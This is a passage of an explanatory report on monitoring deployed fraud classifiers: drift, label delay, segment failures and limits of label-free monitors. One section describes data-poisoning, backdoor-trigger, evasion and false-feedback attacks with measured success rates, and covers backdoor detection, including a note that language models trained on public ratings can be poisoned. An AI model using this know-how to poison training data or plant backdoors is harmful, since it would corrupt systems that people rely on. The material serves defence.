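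The test also shows which faults matter. The researchers simulated 12 weeks of monitoring with five faults and a label delay of 37 days. In week 6, a join was failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have improved performance little. A changed mapping of payment methods was doing more harm. In week 9, correcting the units of money amounts was the most valuable repair, but a test that ignored the population change estimated that it would make performance slightly worse.

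In week 8, performance dropped sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, but the estimate did not reflect the drop, so relying on the method too much is risky. The experiments also used simulated faults and assumed that the team had identified them correctly, although identifying faults is often the hardest part in practice. The paper did not cover label faults.

The payment company can use the same idea after its labels arrive. If deleting the merchant's country from a tenth of its older payments lowers recall from 80% to 75%, and live recall has fallen to 75%, the missing field is enough to explain the fall.

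### A changed relation between input and label

Concept shift is the last cause to check because no log records it. It is also easy to confuse with faulty labels, the first cause to check. If only the relation between input and label changes, the classifier receives the same inputs and makes the same decisions, so the number of alerts stays at 1,790. The table might show 400 true positives and 1,390 false positives, but faulty labels could produce the same counts. (In the grocery example, alerts fell to 1,390 because the fraudsters' payments changed, which is a small covariate shift on top of the concept shift.) The company should therefore be sure of its labels before it concludes that concept shift has occurred.

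The remaining check is to compare how often similar payments turn out to be fraudulent before and after the change. Label shift changes the odds of fraud by about the same proportion for every kind of payment, so when fraud halves, the odds fall by about half for each. If the odds rise for small grocery purchases and fall for electronics, the relation between the kind of payment and fraud has changed, through deliberate manipulation or for some other reason.

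*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* isolated this kind of change using a survey on mental health in the technology industry. The classifier predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment, and it relies heavily on whether a mental-health condition interferes with their work. The researchers built a statistical model of how the survey answers influence one another. Over 20 steps, they weakened the link between work interference and treatment to half its original strength, kept the other links fixed, and generated new respondents at each step. This represents a workforce in which people have the same problems but increasingly try to treat themselves.

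The researchers set a minimum precision of 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Precision fell below this minimum when the link was about 35% weaker. Over 50 repetitions, this breaking point averaged 33%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%, so it is only a rough estimate.

According to the paper's text, recall remained stable, but its extended table shows that recall fell from 0.833 to 0.733, mostly in the second half of the run. In the same table, precision fell by about as much, from 0.783 to 0.688, and the false positive rate rose from 26.1% to 32.8%. Stable recall is therefore not a reliable sign of this type of drift.

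The monitors that tracked only the inputs gave no useful warning, because the inputs had not changed. Neither a test on the work-interference answers nor a check on how the inputs vary together raised an alarm. But the broadest monitor, which measured the largest shift among all 22 inputs, crossed its limit at 14 of 21 steps, some of them before precision had fallen. The researchers attribute this to sampling noise.

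The precision alarm described earlier, which needs labels, comes from the same simulation. With immediate labels, it first went off when the link was 15% weaker, and with a one-week delay, when the link was 25% weaker. It did not go off with delays of a month or a year, but this is weak evidence about the alarm itself because the simulated run lasted only about 35 days. With a one-month delay, only labels from the first three steps arrived in time, and with a one-year delay, none did.

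Simulations like this can show in advance which links to watch. The researchers separately weakened the links for the five inputs with the most influence on the classifier's predictions, and precision fell below the limit only when they weakened the link for work interference. A ranking of inputs by influence would not have shown that the other four links could weaken by half without pushing precision below the limit. However, the figures come from a single survey and simulated respondents, and don't apply to fraud detection.

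### Failures that the total hides

All these checks start from a visible change in the matrix, but a failure in a small segment may not cause one. Suppose one segment, such as payments at petrol stations, has 2% of the frauds, or 20 a day. The classifier normally catches 16 of them and now catches none. Overall recall falls only from 80% to 78.4%, and it is that low on about one day in ten even when the classifier is working normally. A cumulative sum with the settings used earlier would need about seven days of labelled payments to raise an alarm, and it wouldn't show which segment had failed.

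A separate table for petrol stations makes the failure obvious from a single day. If recall were still 80%, the chance of catching none of 20 frauds would be practically zero. The company doesn't need to wait for mature labels, because after one day it would typically have six reported misses and no catches. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) makes the general point that failures often affect only a small part of the inputs and don't show up in overall measures.

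A breakdown can also suggest the cause. In one incident from the focus groups, some customer groups had more false positives and others more false negatives. Because every group was affected, the team suspected an internal fault, and a system supplying the data had indeed failed. A public holiday, by contrast, might affect only one country.

Recall is noisier for a single segment than for all transactions together. In a segment with 20 frauds a day, the standard error of recall is 8.9 points, so a control chart raises an alarm only when the classifier catches ten or fewer. If the segment's recall falls to 60%, the chart raises an alarm on only about one day in four. A company that watches 50 segments of this size can also expect a false alarm about every eight days, compared with one in two years for the overall chart.

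Counting by week helps with both problems. With 140 frauds per segment, a fall to 60% would almost certainly set off the alarm, and false alarms would come only once every two or three months. But a total failure might go unnoticed for up to a week longer. A daily alarm for segments with no catches would detect such a failure sooner.

Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said that false alarms led to fatigue, and that people then silenced alarms that might have revealed real failures. One team in the focus groups reduced the noise by reacting only when several signals changed together, for example when an input was missing more often and the model's predictions also shifted.

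Among hundreds of possible segments, some will look bad by chance, so searching for the worst one after the fact can mislead. SHIFT therefore uses one part of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and the rest to test it. Users also set a minimum subgroup size and a minimum fall in performance, so that the method ignores trivial differences. SHIFT can still miss real failures. In simulations with 8,000 cases from before the change and 8,000 from after it, Singh and colleagues detected a change in the inputs of a subgroup in 94% of runs, but a change in the relation between input and label in only 56%. They set the minimum size to 5% of cases, so the search could have missed a segment as small as the petrol stations.

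## Which attacks show in the matrix

The failures so far were mostly accidents or ordinary changes in the payments. An attacker causes a failure on purpose and may choose one that the matrix doesn't reveal. Two questions help to predict whether an attack will show:

1. Does it change enough cases to move a count?
2. Do those cases receive correct labels?

An attack shows in the matrix once the labels arrive if it affects enough cases to stand out from the ordinary variation in the counts and those cases are labeled correctly. If the labels are missing or wrong, even a large attack can leave the matrix unchanged or change it in a misleading way.

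In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training data or tampers with the model during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after the classifier's release so that the classifier misjudges it. The taxonomy also divides poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning, which this report calls indiscriminate poisoning, makes the classifier worse on inputs of every kind. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning causes errors on any input that carries a trigger.

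### Indiscriminate poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning is the easiest attack to see because it changes many decisions, and most of the people affected have no reason to hide the truth. According to NIST, monitoring precision, recall and accuracy usually reveals it. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers added emails to the training data that were labeled spam but full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then blocked more legitimate mail.

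Suppose a similar attack triples the payment company's false positive rate to 3%, while recall stays at 80%. The classifier now raises 3,770 alerts a day instead of 1,790, which the company notices on the first day without any labels. Once investigators have reviewed the alerts, they find that precision has fallen to 21.2%. The change also coincides with a new model version, so running the old version on the same payments would confirm the source. By then the company has already stopped thousands of honest customers, which is why many defences try to remove the poisoned data before training.

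A patient attacker could spread the damage over many retrainings. If each monthly retraining lowers recall by half a point, a company that starts a new baseline with every model sees 12 small changes, none of them alarming, and loses six points in a year. The company should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed baseline.

### An experiment with label flipping and backdoors

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared an indiscriminate attack with a backdoor under the same conditions. They used two sets of small greyscale images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each set. They trained logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which draw straight boundaries between classes, and a random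 forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

In the label-flipping attack, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. In the backdoor attack, they added a small white square to the same shares of images and labelled those images as one fixed class. They then measured accuracy on clean test images. For the backdoor they also measured the attack success rate, the share of test images from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class once the square was added. The results at 20% poisoning were:

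| Images | Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.4% |
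| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by seven points, but the random forest's by less than one. The forest's losses are barely distinguishable from zero, since chance alone can move accuracy by half a point or more with 2,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the forest lost more accuracy at 5% poisoning (0.7 points) than at 20% (0.2). So even an indiscriminate attack may not show in the matrix if the model is robust to it, although the attack has then done little harm.

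The backdoor worked on 97% to 100% of triggered images at every poisoning rate, including 5%. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of normal on MNIST and within 3.3 on Fashion-MNIST, and in 16 of the 18 comparisons it fell by less than one point. The random forest had the best clean accuracy on both image sets, and the backdoor also worked most reliably in it. A good confusion matrix on clean data is therefore not evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

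Khan and Abusaqer used small images, simple models and a visible trigger, and they describe their study as a compact benchmark. But Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, got a similar result with a small neural network on colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Poisoning only 1% of the training images produced a backdoor that worked 91.7% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. On chest X-rays, the backdoor was easier to notice at 10% poisoning because clean accuracy averaged 75.6% over five runs, compared with 86.6% without poisoning. Most of that drop came from one run that fell to 46.8% for unknown reasons.

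The percentages for flipped labels don't carry over to fraud, because fraud is much rarer than legitimate payments. If 1,000 of 100,000 payments were fraudulent and someone flipped a random 5% of the labels, 50 frauds would be labelled legitimate and 4,950 legitimate payments would be labelled fraud. About 84% of the payments labelled as fraud would then be legitimate. Recorded fraud would also jump from 1% to 5.9% of payments, so the company would probably notice before it trained a model.

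### Backdoors in live traffic

Unlike a clean test set, live traffic may contain triggers, so the live matrix depends on how often the attacker uses the backdoor. Suppose the payment company's classifier passes any payment with a certain combination of harmless-looking details. As long as no fraudster uses that combination, no decision changes and the matrix looks normal, possibly for months.

If 400 of a day's 1,000 frauds then carry the trigger, the classifier catches 480 of the other 600 and recall drops to 48%. At the usual reporting speed, one-day recall is 75.5% instead of 93%. The alarm goes off, but only after the attacker has got 400 payments through. With five triggered frauds a day, mature recall is 79.6%, which looks normal. Splitting the table by the right combination of details would expose the backdoor, because recall for those payments is zero. But the company doesn't know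 which combination to look for, and there are far too many to check.

Targeted poisoning is even harder to see. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business or political group that plants fake likes and comments in a social network's training data to push its content to particular users. Overall performance hardly changes, and an attack aimed at one person changes one case. Other attacks target a group of similar cases, and NIST cites an impossibility result on defending against them. In the matrix, these attacks look like the petrol-station failure in the previous section, which a separate table made obvious.

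### Evasion

Evasion requires no access to the training data. The fraudsters change their own payments until the classifier passes them. Whether the company sees this depends on how many payments they change and whether anyone reports them. The table shows what happens when the company receives extra frauds that all get past the classifier, on top of the usual 1,000:

| Extra frauds a day | Reported by cardholders | False negatives shown | True negatives shown | Recall shown | True recall |
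|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 98,010 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 50 | All | 250 | 98,010 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| 5 | All | 205 | 98,010 | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| 50 | None | 200 | 98,060 | 80.0% | 76.2% |

Fifty reported frauds a day are enough to trigger an alarm. Once the labels arrive, the cumulative sum described earlier needs about two days of payments to trigger it. If the fraudsters had instead disguised 50 frauds that the classifier used to catch, there would still be 1,000 frauds in total and recall would be 75%.

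Five reported frauds a day are too few to detect in daily recall, which typically varies by 1.3 points by chance alone. The company would need about 90 days of labelled payments before the fall reached three standard errors. Investigators have a better chance of noticing the attack if they read the individual reports, because they may spot five similar complaints a day long before those complaints detectably change a rate.

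If 50 frauds go unreported, perhaps because the sums are too small for cardholders to notice, the software counts all of them as correct passes. Recall stays at 80%, and no alarm rule can help because the counts it receives are normal. The only trace is 50 additional true negatives among 98,060, and the daily number of payments varies by more than that.

Real attacks can be simple. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes cases to human analysts when its model is uncertain. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 in which attackers had tried to deceive the model, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Analysts would not have seen a page that the model confidently judged harmless, so the study can't show how many attacks got past the detector.

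The number of failed attempts also doesn't show how many succeeded. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes. These would be true positives in a confusion matrix. One successful attempt became known through a 2022 criminal case in which prosecutors said a man wearing wigs had got fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

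### False feedback

In the attacks above, the labels that arrive are correct. An attacker who can influence the labels has a further advantage, because many companies use the same labels to retrain the classifier and to evaluate it.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that spammers tried to change what Gmail's filter treats as spam by flagging huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. A mail provider that scored its filter against these "not spam" flags would have recorded correctly blocked spam as false positives.

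At the payment company, suppose a gang has opened accounts under stolen identities. Every day the classifier catches 100 of the gang's payments, and when investigators call the "cardholder", a gang member confirms the purchase. The company then retrains its model on these labels. The new model learns to pass the gang's payments, and nobody disputes them:

| | Before the attack | False confirmations begin | After retraining |
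|---|---|---|---|
| True positives shown | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| False positives shown | 990 | 1,090 | 990 |
| False negatives shown | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| True negatives shown | 98,010 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| Precision shown | 44.7% | 39.1% | 41.4% |
| Recall shown | 80.0% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| True recall | 80.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

When the false confirmations begin, the classifier seems to get worse although it hasn't changed. When the retrained model replaces it, true recall falls by ten points, but the dashboard shows higher precision, fewer false alerts and the same recall as the day before, so the company would probably think the new model is an improvement.

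Attackers can also use false reports to harm someone else. Bursztein gives the example of users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. If a dishonest merchant arranged 50 false fraud reports a day against a competitor, the payment company would see 250 missed frauds instead of 200, and recall would fall to 76.2%. Fifty reported evasions would produce the same figures, but the company needs to catch more payments like the evasions and keep approving payments like the falsely reported ones. Retraining on the false reports would make the classifier refuse the competitor's customers, and if the reports continued, each refusal would look justified.

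False feedback can affect any system that learns from its users. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that language models are vulnerable too if their developers train them on public ratings, because some raters may be adversaries. NIST also describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service for sharing and analysing suspicious files, in which someone caused the service to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar variants of it. The service kept updating its classification from new submissions, so the attacker could influence it after release.

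### Known-answer cases and a protected reference set

A company can judge a model without relying on incoming labels by testing it on cases whose answers are already known. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content that every new classifier must classify correctly before release. The company should never train on these cases and should store them where neither users nor the retraining software can change them.

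Suppose the reference set has 1,000 frauds with well-established labels, including 100 that resemble the gang's payments and that the old model caught. The retrained model misses those 100, so its recall on the set is 70% instead of 80%, a drop of about eight standard errors that the company can detect before release. But if the gang's method is new, the set has no examples of it, and recall stays at 80%. The set therefore needs regular additions, each of which could introduce false labels. It is safest to add only cases that someone has confirmed without relying on feedback the attacker may control.

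The company can also send known-answer cases through the live system every day. The same model should give the same case the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a single changed decision is enough reason to investigate. The company doesn't have to allow for label delay or sampling error. This check detects a replaced model, an altered threshold or a broken input, provided the test cases go through the same processing steps as real payments. The company has to mark them as tests in the log to keep them out of the real confusion matrix and the training data.

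Known-answer cases can't reveal a backdoor unless at least one of them contains the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer's poisoned models would have passed most such tests, since their accuracy on clean inputs was almost normal.

Bursztein also suggests comparing the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, which requires no labels. In the gang example, the old model flags 100 payments a day that the new one passes. But a real improvement also changes many decisions, so someone has to check what the changed cases have in common. In this example, they come from a small group of recently opened accounts.

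### Checking the model file and the source of the labels

A file integrity check confirms that the model in use is the one the company approved. When the company approves a model, it calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. The software recalculates the fingerprint whenever it loads the model and does not start if the result differs. The check should also cover the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs, since changing either can have the same effect as changing the model.

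Checking the model file's fingerprint catches a swap made after approval, but a model trained on poisoned data or supplied with a backdoor still has a valid fingerprint. Records of where the training data and the model came from help in these cases, though they depend on honest suppliers.

Detecting false feedback requires a second source of labels that the attacker can't influence. Even if the gang answers the investigators' phone calls, the real owner of a stolen identity can still complain to a bank. The company could keep one table for labels from phone calls and another for losses that banks report, and count how often the two disagree. If the banks eventually report all of the gang's payments, 100 of the 1,090 alerts that investigators cleared in a day turn out to be fraud, or 9.2%, when the usual figure is close to zero. This check is slow, and it fails if the losses never surface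 or if both sources rely on what the same person says.

Limiting each user's influence on the training data is quicker. Bursztein advises capping the number of examples per user or giving each further report from the same user less weight. The gang can get around these limits by opening more accounts, and he notes that such limits have fed a black market in fake ones, but they still make the attack more expensive. He also advises against automatically penalising anyone based on user reports. Following this advice would protect the competitor in the example above.

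### Direct tests for backdoors

A company that suspects a backdoor can examine the training data or the model itself. Tamang tested two established methods for detecting poisoned training images. Both use the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each image. One looks for images that stand out along the main direction in which a class varies. The other splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it is suspiciously small.

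On chest X-rays, the combined score separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate. The methods also worked well on CIFAR-10 when 1% or 5% of the images were poisoned. At 10%, the clustering method flagged nothing in any of five runs, and the other method had an AUROC of 0.545, hardly better than guessing. The backdoor in those models worked 97.2% of the time, and clean accuracy was less than two points below normal, so a company that relied on accuracy and these two tests would have missed it.

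The clustering method probably failed because it only flags clusters that contain at most 35% of their class. At 10% poisoning, half of the images in the attacker's CIFAR-10 class were poisoned, compared with 28% in the X-rays. Tamang has not confirmed this explanation, and it can't explain why the other method failed. The result also conflicts with NIST's general statement that cleaning training data works better when the attacker controls a larger share of it.

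Some runs also raised false alarms. With no poisoning, two of the five CIFAR-10 runs flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, and the other three flagged none. The runs differed only in their random starting point. A team with one trained model wouldn't know whether its run was one that raises false alarms.

These methods need the training data, which a company that buys its model may not have. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, developed tests that work on the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably causes a particular error. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful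 approach in the programme's competitions.

Among classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, one method identified the backdoored models with an AUROC of up to 0.99. But detectors often worked only on the kind of model they were built for. In one image classification round, a team's detector did well on that round's models but poorly on the image classifiers from the rounds before and after it. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could also make detectors less accurate. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

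Clean models also cause false alarms. A model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans, and their detectors often flagged them as deliberate. There may be no complete solution, because research cited by NIST shows that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The distinction may matter little to the company, since it would want to repair an exploitable shortcut in either case.

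Repair is also uncertain. Reese and colleagues report that existing methods can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee its removal. If the payment company finds a backdoor, returning to a model from before the suspected tampering, or training a new one on data it trusts, is probably safer than keeping a repaired model in service.

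## Watching inputs and scores before labels arrive

The payment company can wait four months for some of its labels. During this blind period, it can still track several other signals:

| Signal | Available | What can move it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as amounts and countries | Within minutes | New customers, broken fields | Payments that look the same but have become riskier |
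| Scores | Within minutes | Input changes that affect the model | Input changes that leave the mix of scores as it was |
| Alert rate | Within minutes | Scores that cross the threshold | False alerts replacing true ones |
| Disagreement between two models | Within minutes | Payments unlike those in the training data | Errors that both models make |
| Complaints and overrides | Days to weeks | Decisions that customers or staff think are wrong | Errors nobody notices |

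An override occurs when a staff member reverses the classifier's decision. Unlike the other signals, complaints and overrides reflect a person's judgment of an individual case, so they amount to a few early and unreliable labels. Solozobov notes that factors unrelated to the classifier, such as a new policy or a change in staffing, also affect them.

### The stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

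The population stability index (PSI), which banks use widely, compares how cases are spread over a set of groups now and in a baseline period. The groups can be score bands, countries, or just alerts and passes. If *qᵢ* is the baseline share of group *i* and *pᵢ* is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The index is zero if every share is the same as before, and it has no upper limit.

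The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic doesn't need groups. It compares the share of cases at or below each value, *F*, in the two periods and takes the largest gap:

KS = max |F now(x) − F baseline(x)|

If the share of payments for 50 euros or less has fallen from 60% to 52%, and the change is no larger at any other cutoff, the KS statistic is 0.08. The statistic requires values with a natural order, so it works for amounts but not for countries.

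Now suppose the payment company's alert rate rises from 1.79% to 2.5%. Investigators suddenly have 2,500 alerts a day instead of 1,790, or 40% more. The index for alerts and passes is

(0.0250 − 0.0179) × ln(0.0250 / 0.0179) + (0.9750 − 0.9821) × ln(0.9750 / 0.9821) = 0.0024

The usual limit is 0.2, which the index would reach only if alerts rose to about 11,800 a day, more than six times the normal number. Falls are even harder to detect. If the classifier almost stopped working and raised only 10 alerts a day, the index would be 0.093. With no alerts at all, the result depends on how the software handles empty groups. The index is infinite according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), but the formula in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) leaves out empty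 groups and gives 0.0003.

The index is a poor choice for the alert rate because it depends on how much of the total has moved, and alerts are a tiny part of the total. A control chart works much better. The standard error of the daily alert rate is about 0.04 points, so 2.5% is 17 standard errors above normal. Du Pisanie and colleagues also review the largest relative change in any group, |pᵢ − qᵢ| / qᵢ, which is 40% here, but very small groups trigger it easily.

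None of these measures shows whether the rise comes from more fraud or from more false alerts.

### Where the 0.2 limit comes from

Potgieter and colleagues trace the population stability index's name and limits to a 1994 text by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Other versions, including the one in *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, set the upper limit at 0.2. Yurdakul and Naranjo point out in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that people use these limits without considering the rates of false alarms or missed changes.

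That rate depends heavily on the number of cases. For *B* groups and samples of *m* and *n* cases, the average index when nothing has changed is roughly

(B − 1) × (1/m + 1/n)

*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) confirmed this in 10,000 simulations with samples of 500. For alerts and passes on two ordinary days at the payment company, the average is 0.00002. The value of 0.0024 is about 120 times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With small samples, the limit has the opposite problem and can signal a change when there was none. When Potgieter and colleagues drew samples of 50 cases in ten groups from an unchanged population, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of them.

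A significance test used in place of the limit can flag changes that hardly anyone would call meaningful. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in a customer base of 100,000 goes from 50% to 50.5%, and the KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. Potgieter and colleagues suggest that the company first decide how large a shift in any group it can tolerate, and then test whether the real shift is larger. This is more sensible than using the limit or the KS test, but the company still has to know which shifts harm the classifier.

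### Why the stream alone can't reveal every failure

Imagine two worlds in which the payment company receives the same kinds of payments in the same proportions and runs the same classifier. Only the labels differ:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,790 | 1,790 |
| Frauds among the alerts | 800 | 400 |
| Frauds among the passed payments | 200 | 600 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Precision | 44.7% | 22.3% |

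A label-free monitor receives a stream of inputs and anything that software can compute from them, including scores, alerts and a second model's predictions. This stream has the same distribution in both worlds. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends only on the stream, so

P(alarm in world A) = P(alarm in world B)

If the company sets the monitor to give a false alarm in at most 5% of months in world A, the monitor will detect the failure in at most 5% of months in world B. Observing more payments or using a better statistic can't change this. Solozobov (2026) gives a short version of the argument in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise restricts label-free detection to shifts that affect the inputs.

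A monitor that has no labels and uses no assumptions about how labels relate to inputs therefore cannot separate every harmful change from the harmless ones, even when the inputs change. Suppose foreign payments double in both worlds, and the classifier handles them well in one and badly in the other. The monitor can detect that the payments have changed, but it will raise the alarm equally often in both worlds.

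Concept shift can still change the stream. When the fraudsters in the earlier example switched to small grocery purchases, alerts fell from 1,790 to 1,390, which would be obvious on a chart of the alert rate. The inputs would change much less. If such purchases normally make up 10% of payments, 400 more bring them to 10.4%, which gives an index of 0.0002.

A few labels are enough to tell worlds A and B apart. If investigators review 100 alerts, they will find about 45 frauds in world A and 22 in world B, a difference of more than four standard errors. If the extra frauds were all among the passed payments, the company would have to rely on cardholders' reports, but even then it would typically receive 180 on the first day instead of 60. The company can also exclude world B by assuming that similar payments are as risky as before. Label-free estimates of recall and precision depend on assumptions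 of this kind.

A monitor that tracks only scores can also miss changes in the inputs that leave the distribution of scores the same. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) studied monitors that score how well each new case fits a reference pattern. He constructed an example with two related variables whose averages can both move along a certain line without affecting the distribution of these scores. In simulations, the monitor missed even a massive shift of this kind. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) reports a similar result with images, in which the monitor did not detect handwritten letters chosen so that their scores were distributed like those of digits. The payment company should therefore chart the inputs as well as the scores, since 10,000 gift-card purchases could replace 10,000 hotel bookings with equally low scores.

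### An experiment with 590,540 payments

Solozobov's main experiment, in the paper on evidence sufficiency, used a public set of 590,540 online payments from 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model (logistic regression) on the first 30 days and monitored five later windows of 30 days each. The monitors tracked the scores, 52 inputs and the model's uncertainty. He then altered the data in three ways, more strongly in each successive window:

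| Injected change | Method | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed shift | Noise in inputs, plus 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Concept shift with unchanged inputs | A growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate | 0 of 5 |

Solozobov counted a change as detected if the monitors' combined score fell more than 0.05 below the score for the same window without the injected change. A real company never has that unchanged version to compare against, so the figures don't measure how often an alarm would have gone off. The noise was also large, producing stability indices between 12.9 and 15.1, more than 50 times the limit of 0.25.

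The zero in the last row was certain in advance, because the monitors received identical data with and without the relabelling. It confirms that the software works as expected from the impossibility argument, but it is not independent evidence for that argument. The relabelling also reduced prevalence from 3.4% to 0.2% in the last window, while the model's F1 fell from 0.142 to 0.008. With the same alerts and recall, the lower prevalence alone would reduce F1 to about 0.01. The scenario therefore looks more like a steep fall in fraud than a classifier that has started to miss it.

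Solozobov also simulated blind periods of up to 180 days. The result is a score for "evidence sufficiency", which combines the share of decisions with labels, the age of the labels, the model's F1 and how closely the inputs resemble the baseline. He treats a score below 0.5 as insufficient:

| Simulated change | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.510 | 0.418 | 0.325 | 0.040 |
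| Covariate shift | 0.484 | 0.346 | 0.224 | 0.020 |
| Mixed shift | 0.466 | 0.290 | 0.160 | 0.013 |
| Concept shift with lower prevalence | 0.424 | 0.242 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

Even without any shift, the score drops below 0.5 after about 32 days. Solozobov suggests, as a hypothesis, that companies should verify labels at intervals of less than 30 days. But the 32-day figure depends largely on his settings. He set the weights of the four parts by hand (0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) and chose a formula by which labels lose 45% of their value in 30 days. His reference model was also so weak (F1 of 0.13) that the simulation started close to the limit. A company with a better model or slower-changing fraud would get a different interval.

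The experiment used one dataset and artificial drift, and didn't test model disagreement or complaints. Disagreement might have detected some natural concept shifts, but not this one, because a second model would have received the same unchanged inputs.

### Alarms on harmless shifts

In the first window of the same experiment, the monitors detected the covariate shift although it did no harm. The model's F1 was 0.179 with the added noise and 0.178 without it.

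The stability index can be higher for a harmless shift than for a harmful one. In the earlier example where foreign payments double from 10% to 20%, recall falls from 80% to 76%, but the index is only 0.081, which requires no action by Lewis's limits. If instead the share of payments made by phone rises from 40% to 65%, and the classifier screens phone and computer payments equally well, the index is 0.256. That is high enough to suggest rebuilding the model, even though it works as well as before.

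In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) found that inputs and predictions in real data at IBM drifted by statistically significant amounts while the models' performance remained stable.

Over longer periods, ordinary change can keep the alarms on permanently. In his companion study, Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and monitored 1.37 million loans up to 2018. Even without injected drift, the index for the inputs reached 0.51 in 2009, and all four monitors exceeded their limits every year from 2012. Some of this change may well have been harmful, since the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But the combined alarm was by then at its maximum, so injecting further drift couldn't raise it. Moving the baseline forward with each retraining would avoid this but could hide a slow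 decline.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, testing 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts. It classes seven of the shifts as benign because accuracy fell by less than 4.8 points or improved. Each detector's threshold allowed 5% false alarms when nothing had changed. On a dataset about people's incomes, the shift increased accuracy by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm practically every time. Several of the detectors that were best at finding harmful shifts also raised alarms on most of the benign ones.

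Their own method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model with two aims, to classify a set of labelled older cases correctly and to contradict its earlier predictions on the new ones. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old, but the model can achieve both when the new cases are different, so an unusually low error on the older cases triggers the alarm. CALD caught at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, counting the better of two models for each shift. It raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the benign shifts, but on two others, bank marketing and hospital readmission, it almost always raised a false alarm. These figures may overstate CALD's performance, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose a setting for each test.

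They also explain why no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly. The monitor responds to any movement of cases, but accuracy depends only on how many move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes.

### What assumptions and a few labels add

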